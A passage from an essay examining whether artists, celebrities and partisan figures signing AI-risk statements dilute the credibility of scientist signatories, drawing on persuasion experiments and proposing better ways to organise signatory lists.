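Shanteau's participants became less confident each time they saw an uninformative pair of beads. An actor who signs only because the experts did adds no information either. But if readers treat names as the participants treated beads, his signature will make them less confident in the experts' conclusion.

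Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader rates three computer scientists at 9 out of 10 for credibility and an actor at 5. Adding the actor raises the total from 27 to 32 but lowers the average from 9 to 8, so a reader who adds up the scores is more impressed and a reader who averages them is less impressed.

Experiments on persuasion have had mixed results on which kind of reader is more common. In the four experiments in *The paradox of argument strength*, people found a strong argument less persuasive when it came with a clearly weak one. The topics included building a railway and having a full health check. But *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide* reports that adding one weak claim to two strong ones made no significant difference. One of the main groups in that experiment had only 44 people, so the experiment could easily have missed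 a modest effect.

The effect of an additional name may depend on whether it seems to belong. In experiments from 1981, irrelevant details about a person weakened the predictions people made from that person's group. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that this happened because the details made the person seem less typical of the group. With more typical details, the effect could disappear or reverse. By this reasoning, Kate Bush would weaken a list headed "AI scientists" but not necessarily one headed "people who oppose a rush to superintelligence", because she is as typical of that group as any other signatory.

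In ordinary conversation, people also expect information to be there for a reason, and *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to this expectation. A reader who finds a singer's name under a warning about machine control may assume that the organisers thought the name was relevant to the subject, and then decide that they had poor judgement.

None of these experiments used a list of signatories, and beads are a poor model of celebrities such as Stephen Fry. A newspaper reader sees perhaps six names and may remember one. A reader who remembers only Prince Harry has not averaged him with Hinton.

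The research applies more directly to the wording of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (Sivanathan and Hakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 Americans on warnings about medicines. People judged the overall danger to be less serious when an advert listed minor side effects beside severe ones than when it listed only the severe ones. The preamble to the 2025 statement likewise puts economic obsolescence and lost freedoms in the same sentence as extinction. In 2023, a LessWrong commenter similarly complained that the pause letter's worries about propaganda, jobs and loss of control "water down" the problem. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk avoids this because its single sentence names extinction as the only risk from AI.

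### Officials and fellow researchers

A scientist can keep the public's trust and still lose the respect of colleagues. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats these as separate concerns because only other scientists can properly judge whether someone's work is objective. AI researchers do consider who else is signing, as Ricardo Baeza-Yates did when he signed the pause letter. Others presumably declined to sign because of the names, but nobody has counted how many.

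Researchers' public objections were mostly about substance. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four AI experts were concerned that the pause letter had cited their work. Mowshowitz, who refused to sign the letter, believes it did lasting harm. He says opponents have used it for years as "a club" against anyone who warns about advanced AI, and that it weakened the effect of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk two months later. He blames what the letter asked for. Its best-known supporter, Elon Musk, was famous, but he was running technology companies at the time.

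The researchers probably did not lose much respect by sharing a list with artists. Within a year of Hinton and Bengio signing alongside Fry and will.i.am, employees and chief executives of leading AI companies were publicly calling for ways to pace AI development. If the artists had made insiders embarrassed to raise the subject, the embarrassment did not last. A small loss of respect could have been hidden by the much larger effect of AI's rapid progress.

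There is less evidence from officials. Krishnan objected to the policy. Among supporters, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman quoted in thezvi, took the warning seriously and credited it to "these leading thinkers". Mark Beall, quoted in Hardin's release, wrote that prudence demanded attention when "AI researchers warn of extinction" and technology leaders build bunkers. Both men emphasized the experts and did not mention the performers. That is what one would expect if politicians ignore the names they find unhelpful, but comments from two supporters don't show what officials who ignored the whole statement thought.

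The Oregon petition suggests that officials may be less careful about names than scientists. Opponents of the Kyoto agreement cited the petition in congressional hearings and on the Senate floor before anyone publicised the Spice Girl's name on it. A politician who has quoted a list in public has good reason to resent its organisers if it turns out to contain a joke signature.

### Partisan names

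The strongest experimental evidence of lost credibility concerns a political endorsement. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the effects the following summer with 4,260 Americans. A randomly chosen half read about the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Everyone could then choose articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news sites about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants.

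| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | Fell by 0.85 standard deviations | Rose by 0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | Fell by 0.63 | No clear change |
| Chose *Nature*'s article on vaccines | 23% instead of 37% | No clear change |
| Trust that US scientists are well informed | Fell by 0.13 | No clear change |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | Fell by 0.16 | No clear change |

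The endorsement reduced trust in the journal without noticeably changing anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump. The loss of trust was far larger than the gain, so in an audience divided equally between Biden and Trump supporters, average trust in *Nature*'s knowledge would have fallen by about 0.37 standard deviations. Trump supporters who had not expected the journal to endorse anyone reacted two to three times as strongly as those who had fully expected it.

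Zhang attributes the contrast with Kotcher's results to the kind of advocacy. Telling people how to vote is more extreme than supporting a policy, and it shows readers at once whose side the scientist is on. Hinton and Bengio supported a policy without telling anyone how to vote, and their fellow signatories included both Bannon and Rice.

It is unclear whether the effects of names from both parties cancel out. If each name acted separately and had effects as large as the *Nature* endorsement, Republicans would lose 0.85 standard deviations of trust because of Rice and regain only 0.11 because of Bannon. Democrats would lose and regain the same amounts with the names swapped. Both camps would then trust the statement less than if neither person had signed. But seeing an opponent and an ally together could convince people that the cause is nonpartisan, as the Future of Life Institute hoped.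 Zhang's experiment included only one endorsement, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

Artists' signatures can also look partisan. Several signatories of the Hollywood letter on SB 1047 were known supporters of Gavin Newsom, a Democrat. A conservative who thinks of film stars as Democrats might read Joseph Gordon-Levitt's signature as a political signal, even though the statement favours no party. Ball has warned in debates on AI bills about "negative polarization", in which people oppose a cause because their opponents have adopted it. Mowshowitz shares the worry but refuses to keep quiet because of it.

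### Designing a better list

The best-supported remedy is to check every name before publication. One LessWrong commenter had helped run an earlier petition, where one of two organisers read each name before adding it. The commenter estimated that checking famous signatories by email would delay adding them by 6 to 48 hours, which would do little harm compared with insiders distrusting the whole list. A short list also helps. Under *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, a commenter who had signed the pause letter preferred some aspects of the Center for AI Safety's statement, partly because a list limited to relevant public figures is quicker to verify.

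Both organisers put scientists first. When the 2025 statement had about 32,000 signatures, its website first showed Bengio, Hinton and Russell, followed by seven business, media, military and political figures. None of these ten was an artist. But the order of names on a website has little influence on journalists, many of whom led with Prince Harry. An organiser who wants scientists in the headline would have to leave the more famous names out of the press release or announce them on another day.

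Separate lists would do more, because readers could count the researchers without sorting through everybody else. They would also make dilution less likely, as a singer would no longer seem an odd member of a group of scientists. The two conditions in the 2025 text are a natural way to divide the names. Researchers could sign under the condition about scientific consensus, to say that it does not yet exist. Artists, clergy and politicians could sign under the condition about public buy-in, to say that they have not given their consent. The drawback is that two lists look less like an alliance, and the statement made news largely because unlikely people agreed.

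Published reasons could serve the same purpose without dividing the list. Signatories may describe the subject loosely, as Gordon-Levitt did with superintelligence, but an organiser could reduce that risk by asking everyone the same short question, such as whether they are signing because of their own research, because they trust particular researchers, or because they want a say in the decision. Those who chose the second answer could name the researchers. Readers would then know that Kate Bush was not claiming to have studied the control problem, and her signature would give them no reason to think less of Bengio.
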